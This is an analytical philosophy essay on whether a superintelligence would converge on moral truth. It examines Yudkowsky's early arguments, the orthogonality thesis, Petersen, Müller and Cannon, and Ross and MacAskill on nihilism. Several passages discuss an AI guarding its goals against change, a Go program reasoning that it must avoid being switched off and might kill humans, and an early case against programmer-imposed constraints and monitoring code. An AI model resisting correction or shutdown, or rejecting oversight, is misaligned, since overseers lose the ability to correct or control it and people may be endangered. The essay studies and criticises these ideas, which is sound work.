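An internalist might also deny that B has made a moral judgement. If someone says that lying is wrong but feels no reluctance to lie, an internalist concludes that he does not sincerely believe it. Similarly, a superintelligence might predict every moral verdict perfectly without making any moral judgement of its own, as an anthropologist can describe a tribe's taboos without sharing them. We could not then use internalism to predict what it would do. The philosopher Leonard Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily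 moral?*, likewise argues that people misunderstand what internalism implies when they infer from it and moral realism that a superintelligence would be moral.

Even if B is irrational for ignoring a good reason, as a defender of the convergence claim could argue, it would still flood the valley, and Yudkowsky was predicting what powerful machines would do. So one can accept that moral questions have true answers and that greater intelligence finds them, and still reject his conclusion. The main point of dispute is the premise about redesign, which has to explain why a mind that discovers a true goal would replace its existing goal with it.

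### The missing procedure

Yudkowsky later doubted that intelligence alone would even find moral truth. In *Could Anything Be Right?*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled that he had once thought he knew nothing about morality but had trusted a superintelligence to work it out. He called such a superintelligence a "ghost of perfect emptiness", a mind that starts with nothing built in and reasons its way to the right answer by intelligence alone.

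His objection was that reasoning means running some particular computation. A machine that knows nothing about morality needs a procedure for discovering it. If it lacks one, it needs a procedure for discovering that procedure, and so on. The chain must start in the original program, and a programmer who claims to know nothing about morality has nothing to write there. Even a machine that decides to think about morality must know of some computation more likely to give it the answer than an arbitrary one.

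Yudkowsky quoted his colleague Marcello Herreshoff's remark that people run a program only if they do not know its output but do know an important fact about the output. For example, someone who multiplies two long numbers on a calculator does not know what will appear on the screen, but knows that it will be their product. In the 1990s, Yudkowsky knew no such fact about the output of a superintelligence, so he had no grounds for calling that output morality.

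Programmers who do not know the laws of physics could still build an AI to discover them, because they know that a successful theory predicts what instruments record, and they can build in that test. Yudkowsky had neither an answer to what is moral nor a test for recognizing one, so he could not build an AI to discover morality in the same way.

He also thought that complete ignorance would leave the word "right" without a meaning. He asked what would make something a morality, rather than just a stone tablet with "Thou shalt murder" written on it, if humans did not perceive it, did not want to perceive it and would never find any argument for adopting it. His solution was to start from one's own moral responses, for instance that joy is better than sorrow, and correct them later if necessary. A mind with a different starting point might be asking a different question when it works out what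 to do.

One commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky had misstated the "no free lunch" theorems of computer science, which he had cited in support. Yudkowsky had written that no plan beats any other on average in a universe of maximum disorder. The commenter replied that the actual universe is not like that and that the theorems concern an average over all possible goals. Another commenter argued that the stone tablet shows only that a morality could be arbitrary, not that people must already know something about morality, and added that the intuitions in human DNA might be just as arbitrary.

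The second reader is right that intuitions aren't correct just because humans have to start from them. But neither comment explains how an empty mind would find morality. If morality could be wholly unknown to us, a machine would have even more need of a way to find it.

A better answer for the moral realist is that ordinary rationality is the missing procedure, and anything able to reason already has it. Every rational system would then discover morality, as Yudkowsky said in 1999. In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, another 2008 essay, he argued against such generalisations because the range of possible minds is so large that, whatever one mind does, some other possible mind does differently. One can refuse to call that other thing a mind, or to call it rational. But if "rational" means "arrives at the true goals", rational machines do so by definition, and the question is then whether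 a powerful machine will be rational in this sense.

*No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science*, a later reply to people who used Yudkowsky's argument as a refutation of moral realism, points out that he meant it to cover mathematics and science too. A mind that no proof can persuade does not make arithmetic a matter of opinion, and the same reasoning applies to ethics. Moral realism can therefore still be true, but the convergence claim is harder to defend. A mind that could not learn any physics would build nothing that works, while machine B can build an excellent dam and ignore morality.

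### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) generalized his doubts about moral machines. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph. If one axis is intelligence and the other is final goals, almost every point on the graph represents a possible agent.

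By intelligence Bostrom meant roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. On this definition the thesis is quite plausible, because a search for the best plan can work the same way whatever counts as best. A chess program built to lose can examine the same moves as one built to win. Bostrom imagined machines whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate the digits of pi or maximise the number of paperclips. He thought such a machine would be easier to build than one with human-like values.

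Bostrom's orthogonality thesis gets some support from David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot motivate action without a desire. If so, a machine that discovered a moral truth would not act on it unless it also had a suitable desire. But Bostrom did not want to depend on Hume, so he gave several ways the thesis could be true even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves. A machine might have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs. It might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring them. Or it might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to human beliefs and desires.

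Bostrom argued that even if there are objective moral facts that move anyone who fully comprehends them, an agent could be brilliant at planning and lack the faculty for comprehending them. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man who cares about his future pains normally, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom took no stand on that, because the man could plan extremely well even if he were irrational.

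The "more or less" in the thesis allows for some exceptions. A very simple mind may not have enough memory for a complicated goal. A system may need some intelligence before its goals can guide its decisions, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also noted that the thesis is about what is logically possible, and does not imply that programmers would find it easy to give a superintelligence whatever goal they like.

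The orthogonality thesis contradicts the claim that every sufficiently intelligent mind must end up with the true goals. But Yudkowsky's estimate in *Singularity Analysis* was a probability about the seed AIs that humans could design. A machine that pursues paperclips forever might be possible even if no realistic project would ever produce one. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people often defend the bare possibility and then argue as if they had shown that hostile AI is likely. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses a more careful version, which denies only that training a very capable system guarantees it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare or "the objective moral good".

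Some evidence suggests that intelligence and morality go together in humans. In a summary of his article, Dung says that we should expect a more intelligent person to be better at moral reasoning, other things being equal. He cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists and other intellectuals of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany. But many leading scientists were Jewish or lived in countries at war with Germany, so they had other reasons to oppose it. They also had the ordinary human capacity for sympathy, so we cannot infer from their example what intelligence would do without it.

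Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, considered three ways greater intelligence might make an AI treat people better: it might find good behaviour useful for its other goals, have a lasting benevolent disposition, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They concluded that these routes are either insufficient or unlikely to occur in a highly intelligent AI unless people design for them. For instance, how useful an AI finds good behaviour depends on what humans can offer or threaten, and a superintelligence may need nothing from them.

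### Why an agent would keep its goals

Yudkowsky asked whether a superintelligence would choose arbitrary or rational goals. Another, more direct objection to his premise about redesign is that an agent has to judge goals by some standard, and the standard it has is its present goals. Bostrom argued that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in the future, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. He called this tendency goal-content integrity.

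Suppose that machine B considers replacing its scoring rule with A's. It predicts that it would then build dams upstream and make 800 tonnes a day instead of the 1,000 it could have made. Under its present rule, the change would lose 200 tonnes a day and bring no benefit, so B rejects it. Greater intelligence would help B foresee the loss and protect its rule against accidental changes.

This undermines the assumption that arbitrary goals face the same risk at each redesign. Suppose the risk of losing such a goal starts at 1% and halves with each redesign, as the mind gets better at copying its goals accurately. The risks then add up to less than 2% (1% + 0.5% + 0.25% and so on), so the goal has at least a 98% chance of surviving any number of redesigns. Whether arbitrary goals fade therefore depends on how quickly a mind learns to protect them. A crude seed AI might damage its goals by accident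 before it learned to protect them, but such accidents would not tend to replace false goals with true ones.

Bostrom listed cases in which an agent would change its final goals on purpose. It might do so to win the trust of others who can see its goals and will deal with it only if it values keeping promises. It may want to satisfy or frustrate other agents' preferences about its goals. It may already want to become a certain kind of agent, such as a compassionate one. Or storing part of its goals may take more memory than that part is worth to it. In each case the agent's reason for changing comes from what it already wants, so these cases give no general reason to expect convergence on moral truth.

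The argument works best for an agent with a definite goal. Humans often let their goals drift, and Bostrom suggested that this may be because they do not know exactly what their goals are. An AI that was also unsure of its goals would have a reason to keep thinking about what they are.

### Petersen's argument from coherence

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, the philosopher Steve Petersen (2016) bases a defence of moral superintelligence on this kind of uncertainty. He begins with the difficulty of stating a goal. Telling an AI to maximise paperclips leaves open whether staples count, whether a clip 20 nanometres long counts, and whether a clip still counts when there is no paper left to hold. Programmers cannot settle every such question in advance, so the AI will have to learn what its goal is.

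Petersen argues that an AI could learn its final goal by adjusting its goals and beliefs until they fit together. This is his answer to a problem he calls Hume's dilemma. To learn is to correct oneself by some standard, and any standard by which the AI corrects its final goal looks like its real final goal. If it has no standard, the change is arbitrary and it has learned nothing. Petersen replies that coherence is a substantial enough standard to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself. People seem to do something similar when they work out what they really want, as when Dickens's Scrooge comes to value good company over money.

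Petersen then argues that coherence leads to ethics, because a coherent plan requires cooperation with one's future selves. He borrows an example from the philosopher Sharon Street, a character named Hortense who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. But she knows she will want to cancel when the day comes, so she has to hire thugs to drag her there. Petersen thinks Bostrom should call her irrational even as a planner, because she fails to preserve her own goals from one day to the next.

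A program can copy itself or split, which blurs the line between its future self and somebody else. So an AI will see no sharp difference between its own later goals and those of its successors. Petersen extends this backwards to the AI's designers, whose intentions help determine its goal, and from them to everyone else. The AI ends up looking for a goal that makes the best sense of what all creatures want. He thinks this search is plausibly ethical reasoning itself.

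The weakest step in the argument is the one from successors to predecessors. An AI has a reason to want its successors to share its goals, because they will carry those goals out, but it has no similar reason to adopt its predecessors' goals. Children often understand exactly what their parents wanted them to become and still become something else. The lack of a sharp line between persons also does not make them the same, just as dusk does not make day and night the same.

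Coherence alone also doesn't rule out terrible goals. Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who argued that a Caligula who wants to maximise suffering could be thoroughly coherent. Petersen therefore also relies on what an AI would believe about persons. He admits that his argument may not cover simple goals. If somebody could specify a paperclip exactly by its alloy, shape and size, an AI might have nothing to learn, and "we would still be in serious trouble".

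He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. He finds each claim in the argument plausible but the whole chain much less so. Six independent steps, each 82% likely to be right, would together have about a 30% chance. His estimate is not negligible, but it is far below Yudkowsky's confidence in 1998.

Petersen's machine also differs from Yudkowsky's in learning its goals from what people and other creatures want. This gives it at least the beginnings of a procedure for finding out what is right. But it also means that Petersen's argument gives little support to the idea that the true goal might have no place for humans. The early view needed moral facts that do not depend on human wishes, and the argument does not supply them.

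### Realists and other doubters of orthogonality

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. They doubt it for general intelligence, which includes the ability to step back and ask which goals matter. They imagine a vastly improved Go program. People who fear such a program suppose it could work out that it cannot win if it is switched off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it could not also work out that some things are more important than winning at Go. They find it arbitrary to assume that a program able to think far enough beyond the board to be dangerous could not also think about ethics.

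But the difference exists because the thought that it must stay switched on helps the program win, while the thought that other things matter more does not. The program could understand both thoughts and act only on the first, just as machine B knows that drowning people is wrong but doesn't act on that knowledge.

Müller and Cannon point out that humans reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. This is true, but humans care about many things and can use one concern to criticise another. A man may give up gambling because he loves his children. A machine with a single goal has no other concern to weigh against it. A machine with several goals could reflect as humans do, but the goals it ended up with would depend on the ones it started with. Human reflection is good evidence that thinking can change a mind's goals, but much weaker evidence that it would lead all minds to the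 same ones.

Müller and Cannon also discuss whether a machine could have moral insight without moral motivation. Kant thought that greater rationality brings both a better grasp of morality and a stronger motive to follow it, and Hume denied this. Müller and Cannon say that anyone who relies on insight without motivation needs to argue that it is possible. That is fair, but anyone who relies on the convergence claim needs to show that insight without motivation is impossible, or at least rare, and Yudkowsky had not done so in 1998. Müller and Cannon do not claim that more intelligent beings are automatically more ethical, or assume that an ethical superintelligence would want humanity to continue. They think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they do not advocate this view.

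*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. This objection is about how likely such a machine is, but the orthogonality thesis claims only that one is possible. Even if intelligence always comes with richer values than making paperclips, those values need not be the true ones. Evolution, for example, produced both wolves that live in packs and tigers that fight other tigers for territory.

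*Against Coercion* (2026) makes the recent argument closest to Yudkowsky's. It compares moral truths to mathematical ones and argues that, if moral realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, the AI will align itself with objective values whether or not its designers want this. The argument depends on what counts as a genuine moral agent. If such an agent follows the moral truth by definition, we still need to know whether a superintelligence would be one. If it only has to understand moral truth and have obligations, the conclusion does not follow, because *Against Coercion* itself says that moral agents can break moral laws, though not physical ones.

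## The argument that an AI could act without knowing what is right

A young AI has to act before it has found out what is right. If its programmers give it a starting goal, they are guessing what is right, but without one it seems to have no reason to do anything. Yudkowsky's solution was the interim goal system, a design for an AI that starts with no given goals and acts as if some unknown goal has value. He listed it among the contents of "Coding a Transhuman AI" when he announced that essay in September 1998. He used the same reasoning to persuade people that they should create a superintelligence.

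In January 1999 Yudkowsky compared his approach with utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. Anyone who programs a utilitarian AI has to give the goal of happiness a positive value without justifying it. Yudkowsky wanted to start with all goals at zero value and justify each one with "a chain of logic leading right back to a blank slate". He told the list that he now had such a chain.

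### From a blank slate to a first goal

When Yudkowsky claimed that a reasoning system would produce its own goals whatever it started with, Bostrom answered "What?!?" On 24 February 1999 Yudkowsky set out the steps for him:

1. The AI starts with no goals.
2. It considers two propositions, exactly one of which is true. Either at least one goal has a value other than zero, or every goal has a value of zero. It does not know how probable each of them is.
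3. It works out what each proposition would mean for a choice. If every goal has a value of zero, all options are equally good, so this possibility cannot favour any of them and drops out of the comparison.
4. It therefore acts as if some goal, G, has value, although it knows neither what G is nor how much G is worth.
5. It applies what it knows about goals in general to G. For example, thinking about a goal helps to achieve it, so "think about G" becomes a goal with positive value, and the AI has something to do.

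Yudkowsky stressed that the AI acts as if G exists without assuming that it does. Similarly, a doctor may think that her patient will probably die whatever treatment she chooses. She can ignore that possibility when choosing, without becoming more optimistic, because her choice makes no difference if it is true.

Yudkowsky admitted that the last step requires the AI to know something about the world, because it has to describe its options. But he thought that any AI able to learn and to reflect on its own thinking would form general rules about goals. It could also use its programmers' instructions as evidence. If they had entered the goal "make humans happy", the AI could work out from this its own value for human happiness, which he thought would probably be positive.

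The same reasoning led Yudkowsky to conclude that humans should build a superintelligence. He reconstructed the argument in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, a 2008 essay available on the site Read the Sequences. Philosophers have failed to work out the meaning of life in 2,500 years, so the problem is probably too hard for humans, and they should create a superintelligence to solve it. He had a similar answer for people who feared that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity. Either wiping out humanity is right, or nothing is right, in which case building the machine cannot be wrong. This answer omits the possibility that a superintelligence does wrong, which Yudkowsky set aside because he accepted the convergence claim.

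The argument still has supporters. *Real meaning of life has been found*, a post on LessWrong, quotes the passage of the Meaning of Life FAQ in which Yudkowsky answers "Yes" to the question of whether an AI with a blank-slate goal system can reason to any nonzero goals. The post argues that Yudkowsky was wrong to abandon this view.

### The arithmetic

The third step is a claim about expected value. To find an option's expected value, one multiplies the value it would have under each possibility by one's credence in that possibility (a degree of confidence between 0 and 1), then adds the results.

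Let *n* be the AI's credence in nihilism, and let *V*(A) be the value of option A if something does have value. Under nihilism A is worth 0, so its expected value is *n* × 0 + (1 − *n*) × *V*(A). The difference between two options A and B is then

(1 − *n*) × (*V*(A) − *V*(B)).

Unless *n* is exactly 1, the factor (1 − *n*) is positive, so A comes out ahead whenever *V*(A) is greater than *V*(B). The credence in nihilism changes the size of the lead but never the order. Suppose that, if anything has value, building a superintelligence scores 10 and waiting scores 4:

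| Credence in nihilism | Building | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

This part of the argument is correct. Someone who is 99% sure that nothing matters should make the same choices as someone who is certain that something does, as long as nihilism is the only alternative and every option has equal value under it.

In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky points out that the argument works just as well if everything has a value of 100 instead of zero. With a credence of 0.5 in that possibility, building scores 50 + 5 = 55 and waiting scores 50 + 2 = 52, so building still leads by 3. A possibility does not affect the choice if it gives every option the same value, whatever that value is. Yudkowsky thinks he missed this because he regarded utility as a kind of stuff that outcomes contain, and took "meaningless" to mean that they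 contain none. In decision theory, utilities only represent preferences between outcomes, and adding 100 to all of them leaves those preferences unchanged.

The slate is also not completely blank, because an AI could do all these calculations and then do nothing unless somebody had programmed it to choose the option with the highest expected value. Critics often make the more general point that one can derive an "ought" only from another "ought". According to the 2008 essay, Yudkowsky used to answer that the same reasoning would prove that nothing exists, because a real thing can come only from another real thing. Since things obviously exist, he thought this kind of reasoning must be flawed.

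The comparison may show that a first "ought" could exist, but not what it is or how an AI would get to it. In the interim goal system, the programmer supplies it by writing the rule for choosing. That rule is a much weaker assumption than a goal like happiness, and every AI design needs such a rule. But because the programmer supplies it, logic alone does not produce the AI's motivation.

### What an unknown goal recommends

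The AI also needs a basis for the scores of 10 and 4. If it knows only that G has some value, it does not know whether building or waiting scores higher under G.

Alejandro Dubrovsky, another list member, raised this problem in December 1998 when he asked how Yudkowsky could assume that the unknown values were positive, since discovering the meaning of life might turn out to be good or bad. Yudkowsky (1998) replied that nobody can know whether life is good or bad, but that it is "unqualifiedly good" for a superintelligence to find out which and act on the answer. The superintelligence would then serve the correct value, whatever it turned out to be.

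Suppose an AI can press a button. It has a credence of 0.5 that pressing the button is worth 10 under G and 0.5 that pressing it is worth −10. The expected value of pressing is 5 − 5 = 0, the same as leaving the button alone, so knowing that G exists does not help the AI choose. But if the AI could find out what G is first, it would press the button only if doing so was worth 10, which has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 = 5. Yudkowsky was therefore right that an agent with an unknown goal generally has a reason to investigate it, even when it has no reason to do anything else.

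The strength of that reason depends on how reliable the investigation is and what harm it might do. If it gives the right answer 80% of the time, the AI will press the button in half of all cases and expect to gain 8 − 2 = 6 each time, so the investigation is worth 3 instead of 5. If it is no better than a coin toss, it is worth nothing. If a perfectly reliable investigation has a one-in-ten chance of destroying something worth 60 under G, the AI expects to gain 5 and lose 6. An investigation that might kill all humans could cause a loss of this kind, because humanity may be one of the things that G requires.

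A slower investigation might avoid this drawback. In *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (2018), an interview by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the philosopher William MacAskill imagines ten billion people spending 10,000 years studying what has value before they settle the stars. If humanity or its descendants last a billion years, this would take only 0.001% of that time. This plan also serves a goal that is still unknown. To get from "find out what G is" to "build a superintelligence", Yudkowsky needed to show that a superintelligence is the best way to find out and that it would act on what it found.

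Yudkowsky let the designer decide what to link G to. In *Comparative AI disasters*, posted two days after his reply to Bostrom, he explained that his usual design links G to the advantage that superintelligence has over present intelligence. For the comparison with Bostrom's joy-maximising AI, he linked G instead to the evidence that pleasure is good and pain is bad. The cancelling step is the same in both versions, but the first AI tries to become more intelligent and the second tries to produce pleasure. Which goal the AI pursues depends on what the programmers tell it about G, and the cancelling step only makes it take that information seriously.

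Bostrom objected that people are not so ignorant of what is right. In their December 1998 exchange on Yudkowsky's logic, he said that probably everyone on the list knew that it is wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun, and that they could write down many other moral statements they all agreed on. If so, G is partly known. It might include the survival of people now alive, in which case it is no longer clear that one should bring about the Singularity no matter what.

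Yudkowsky conceded that if his premise of ignorance was false, "it takes my argument with it". But he would not say he knew torture was wrong. He thought it at least 90% likely that torture is not right, and listed other possibilities, such as that intensity of experience is the ultimate good, or that God chose everything that happens. He added that he would cheerfully shoot a torturer.

This answer does not establish the ignorance his argument needed, because an expected-value calculation can work with credences short of certainty. If someone has a credence of 0.9 that an act is worth −10 and a credence of 0.1 that it is worth 10, its expected value is −8, and they have a strong reason not to do it. Most people are at least as confident that killing everybody is wrong as they are that torture is wrong. So if the AI or its makers know nothing about G, they have little reason to do anything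 except investigate. If they know as much as Yudkowsky admitted, they already have a reason not to kill everybody.

Yudkowsky told Bostrom to leave such moral obligations to the superintelligences. He said the superintelligences would be bound by the reasoning for protecting people now alive if, and only if, that reasoning was right. He admitted that there would be "a REAL problem" if they were not bound by morality at all, and said that he saw no way of finding out except to try. It is odd for someone who compares expected values to accept this, because nobody will be able to repeat the trial if it goes wrong.

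By February 2000, Yudkowsky had changed the design in a way that helps with the earliest stage. He now wanted a "comparative, rather than a quantitative, goal system", in which programmers would enter the statement that the humans want the AI to do a certain thing. The statement decides what the AI does when all else is equal, so an AI that knows nothing about G would do what people ask. This is much safer than acting at random, but the AI can ignore the statement whenever all else is not equal.

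### Fabulich's third possibility

Even if G were known, the argument would have a gap, because the choice between "some goal has value" and "no goal has value" may not cover every case. Fabulich (1998) pointed out on 6 December that many people live without any objective meaning and still find some choices better than others. They do what they judge best, which he called pursuing their self-interest, in a technical sense that applies even to Mother Teresa. He asked why a superintelligence would not pursue its own interests in the same way.

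In March 1999 Fabulich turned this into an objection to the interim goal system. Perhaps value is agent-relative, so that a goal can give one agent a reason without giving every other agent the same reason. Two runners in a race can each have a good reason to win, although there is no result that both have reason to want. If all value is like this, we can't say whether a goal has value without saying for whom. This third possibility still affects the choice of what to do, because it does not make all options equal. Each person would have reason to do particular things, which may conflict with what a superintelligence should do.

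His example was an AI that wants to break him down for spare parts. The AI may give this a positive value while he gives it a negative one, and if value is agent-relative, both are correct. The AI would not have discovered a fact that he had missed. He expected the AI to win such a conflict, so he concluded that he should not support its creation.

Suppose that a person divides her credence between the three possibilities, and that building a superintelligence would cost humans 20 by their own standards while waiting would cost them nothing. These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones:

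| Possibility | Credence | Building | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has value | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Value is objective | 0.3 | 10 | 4 |
| Value is agent-relative | 0.4 | −20 | 0 |
| **Expected value** | | **−5** | **1.2** |

Building now scores 0.3 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −5, and waiting scores 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. Nihilism still makes no difference. With these values, building scores higher than waiting only if the credence in objective value is more than three and a third times the credence in agent-relative value.

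Yudkowsky could have disputed the values in this example. He believed that a nanotechnology war might kill everyone while people waited, so he would not have set the loss from waiting at zero. Humans' loss from waiting would have to exceed 15.5 for building to come out ahead. That is a legitimate argument about dangers, but it depends on evidence about wars and machines, whereas the cancelling argument was supposed to work for people who knew nothing about what matters.

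Yudkowsky had already considered something close to this possibility. In December 1998, Dubrovsky had suggested that moral questions might have several answers, depending on the observer, and that a person could still be in the wrong. Yudkowsky granted this and said that "opinion-independent" might be a better term for what he meant. But he saw no scenario of this kind that was comparably plausible and also counted heavily against the Singularity. In the table's terms, he thought that 0.4 was too high or that −20 was too low. He was right to accept that the third possibility has to be weighed, but he gave no estimate. Three months earlier, he had also written that superintelligences might kill everyone for the sake of efficiency, an outcome that almost anybody would consider very bad.

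In January 1999 he took a harder line. He wrote that the results of assuming an objective answer take priority over any results of assuming that morality is a matter of taste. He took "subjective" to mean that evolution was controlling him. Evolution does explain why people fear death, but explaining where a preference came from does not remove it from the calculation. And if the objective possibility takes priority however improbable it is, he is no longer maximising expected value, and the arithmetic that ruled out nihilism does not support his new rule.

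### Whether the revised design escapes

Yudkowsky replied to Fabulich the same day, saying that the published account of the interim goal system was out of date. In that message, he also separated the design from objective morality and let critics add "to the AI" after "most correct". He thought that merely assuming a most correct option existed gave the AI enough information to choose, even if it started with no goals.

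An AI that knows only that one option is the most correct still lacks a test for recognising that option, just as someone who knows that exactly one lottery ticket will win does not know which ticket to buy.

Yudkowsky expected the AI's general knowledge to supply this. His new "Prime Directive" for the design was to keep the AI's choices dependent on its reasoning as a whole, so that its goals would be spread through everything it knew and not stored in a few labelled places. A day later he wrote more simply that choices are the result of knowledge. He had come to this idea in February, when he realised that a goal could be a stored shortcut. A chess player who tries to control the centre does not work out each time why this helps to win. If she forgets the rule but still understands chess, she can work it out again. Yudkowsky hoped that an AI could recover its goals in the same way after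 redesigning itself.

But the chess player can recover the rule only because she still wants to win. An AI whose goals are spread through its knowledge can recover them only if some of that knowledge is about what is good. In that case, the starting point came from the programmers or from whatever the AI learned from.

If the revised design works and the AI chooses what is most correct to the AI, Fabulich's objection becomes stronger. He had claimed that he had no reason to support an AI that might correctly, by its own standards, use him for spare parts, not that an AI would be unable to act. When Yudkowsky separated the design from objective morality, he made the AI independent of a doubtful philosophical position, but he also gave up the link between what the AI would choose and what humans have reason to want. An argument that everyone should help build the AI needs that link, because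 the AI's answer gives Fabulich a reason to accept the result only if it is correct for everybody.

### "Right" and what persuades every mind

In 2008 Yudkowsky explained why he had overlooked the third possibility. He had thought of "should" as an abstract essence that would compel any mind that derived it. Without noticing, he had assumed that a logic able to compel any mind is what humans mean by "right". *That Tiny Note of Discord*, the next essay on Read the Sequences, identifies this assumption as the flaw in the whole argument.

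In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky warns that he was working from memory and could not bear to reread his old writing. But his posts from the time support the diagnosis. In January 1999 he described objective morality as an unknown physical object that corresponds roughly to human goals and "motivates superintelligences". That month he also proposed defining it as the set of choices that a superintelligence makes. Both descriptions equate what is right with whatever motivates a sufficiently intelligent mind.

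An argument could persuade every possible mind and still have nothing to do with kindness, fairness or anything else that people call morality. If a flaw common to all reasoning systems made them want to count to a million, that would not make counting to a million right.

This confusion affected the arithmetic. If "right" means "compelling to every mind", then "nothing is right" covers every case in which no goal compels every mind. *That Tiny Note of Discord* explains "life is meaningless" in this way, as the case where superintelligences do not produce their own motivations from pure logic. Most people would not call life meaningless in that case, since parents could still love their children and people could still prefer not to be killed. But Yudkowsky gave every option there a value of zero.

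In the example above, he would in effect have added the 0.4 for agent-relative value to the 0.3 for nihilism and treated the combined 0.7 as irrelevant to the choice. Building would then have scored 3 and waiting 1.2, so he would have built. According to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he noticed in 2000 that some people might want an AI not to kill them even if life is meaningless. Fabulich had said much the same on the list a year earlier.

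Yudkowsky also blamed the cancelling argument for making him careless. Because he thought he had proved that the case in which life is meaningless did not matter, he saw no need to define "meaning" or "intelligence" exactly, and he had little interest in trying to refute his belief that life has meaning. He concluded that one cannot set aside a gap in one's understanding and then plan as if it did not matter. That is too strong as a general rule, since the doctor with the dying patient reasons safely without knowing whether the patient can be helped. But she knows what it would mean for the patient to be beyond help, and Yudkowsky had not worked out what it would mean for life to have no meaning.

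### Nihilism in later philosophy

Academic philosophers later asked whether one may set nihilism aside. In *Rejecting ethical deflationism* (2006), Jacob Ross discussed theories that undermine the importance of ethical questions, such as nihilism and relativism. He argued that whether to accept a theory as a basis for action should depend on the probability that it is true and on its disparity, which is the value of the best option according to the theory minus the average value of the other options.

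If a theory gives three options the values 10, 4 and 2, the average of the two worse options is 3, so the disparity is 10 minus 3, or 7. Nihilism has a disparity of zero, since no option is better than the others. Ross called such theories absolutely deflationary and concluded that one must reject them as a basis for action, however probable they are. This conclusion is close to Yudkowsky's third step. Both were concerned with how to act, not with whether nihilism is true.

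Other theories reduce the disparities between options without eliminating them, and Ross thought that in these cases one has to compare both probabilities and disparities. Suppose that someone has a credence of 0.1 in a theory on which her choice of career makes a difference of 100, and 0.9 in a theory on which it makes a difference of 5. Multiplying each credence by the disparity gives 10 for the first theory and 4.5 for the second, so she has more reason to act on the first theory, even though she thinks it is probably false.

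This way of weighing theories does not help Yudkowsky against Fabulich. In the example with three possibilities, objective value has a weight of 1.8 (a disparity of 6 times a credence of 0.3), and agent-relative value has a weight of 8 (a disparity of 20 times a credence of 0.4). The greater weight therefore goes to agent-relative value, under which waiting is the better choice.

MacAskill (2013), in *The Infectiousness of Nihilism*, argued that Ross's defence fails. The difficulty begins with how to interpret nihilism. It can mean that options have no value at all, rather than a value of zero. If every option had a value of zero, all options would be equally good, but a nihilist may deny even this because it still compares their value.

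The difference is like that between scoring 0 in an exam and never taking it. The average of 10 and 0 is 5, but the average of 10 and a missing mark is undefined. If building is worth 10 under one theory and has no defined value under nihilism, its expected value is also undefined. This holds for any credence in nihilism above zero, even one in a million. Almost nobody can rule nihilism out completely, so it would make almost everyone's expected values undefined. MacAskill called this infectiousness and regarded it, along with the wider problem of options that cannot be compared, as a serious obstacle to handling moral uncertainty with expected values.

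A teacher averaging a student's marks would leave out a missing one. Yudkowsky did something similar when he dropped nihilism and "renormalized" the remaining probabilities, rescaling them to add up to 1. But doing this with theories of value requires a principle that permits it, and MacAskill argued that the principle Ross relied on conflicts with more plausible principles of rationality and leads to preference cycles.

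A cycle can arise, for example, if the principle is that one should prefer A to B when at least one theory one takes seriously ranks A above B and none ranks B above A. Suppose that a woman is choosing between teaching, nursing and law, and takes three theories seriously. One ranks teaching above nursing, another ranks nursing above law, and the last ranks law above teaching. None of them provides a way to compare the remaining career with the two it ranks. By this principle she should prefer teaching to nursing, nursing to law, and law to teaching, so whichever career she picks, she should prefer another.

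Nihilism alone could not produce this cycle, because the cycle requires theories that compare some options but not others. One could therefore restrict the principle to theories that compare no options at all. This would preserve the advice to ignore nihilism, but one would have to explain why a theory that compares no options should be treated differently from one that merely doesn't compare the options at hand. The question did not arise for Yudkowsky in the 1990s because he had defined nihilism as the proposition that every goal has a value of exactly zero.

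## Why human values were not to be built in

Yudkowsky forbade programmers to add goals, such as a rule against harming people, to an AI that could start without any. When he announced "Coding a Transhuman AI" in September 1998, its contents included a section called "The Prime Directive: No Asimov Laws". Asimov's fictional robots have three built-in laws, which require them to protect humans first, obey orders second and preserve themselves third. Yudkowsky's directive was "Never allow arbitrary, illogical, or untruthful goals to enter the AI."

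Yudkowsky used the word "coercions" for goals or rules that programmers impose on an AI and that it could not have reasoned its way to. In February 1999 he told Bostrom that programmers enforce such an arbitrary goal with special-case code, then protect it with monitoring code and sections that the AI may not touch. If a goal has reasons behind it, he said, they can instead explain to the AI what the goal is for and what could go wrong without it.

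Explanation works well for precautions. An AI that knows it makes mistakes has a reason to ask before it deletes a file, whatever it is trying to achieve. But explaining the benefits of something persuades only an AI that already cares about those benefits. Nobody can explain why human life matters to a machine that cares about nothing, so on this account human survival is an arbitrary goal unless logic alone can show that it matters.

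### The debate over the Prime Directive

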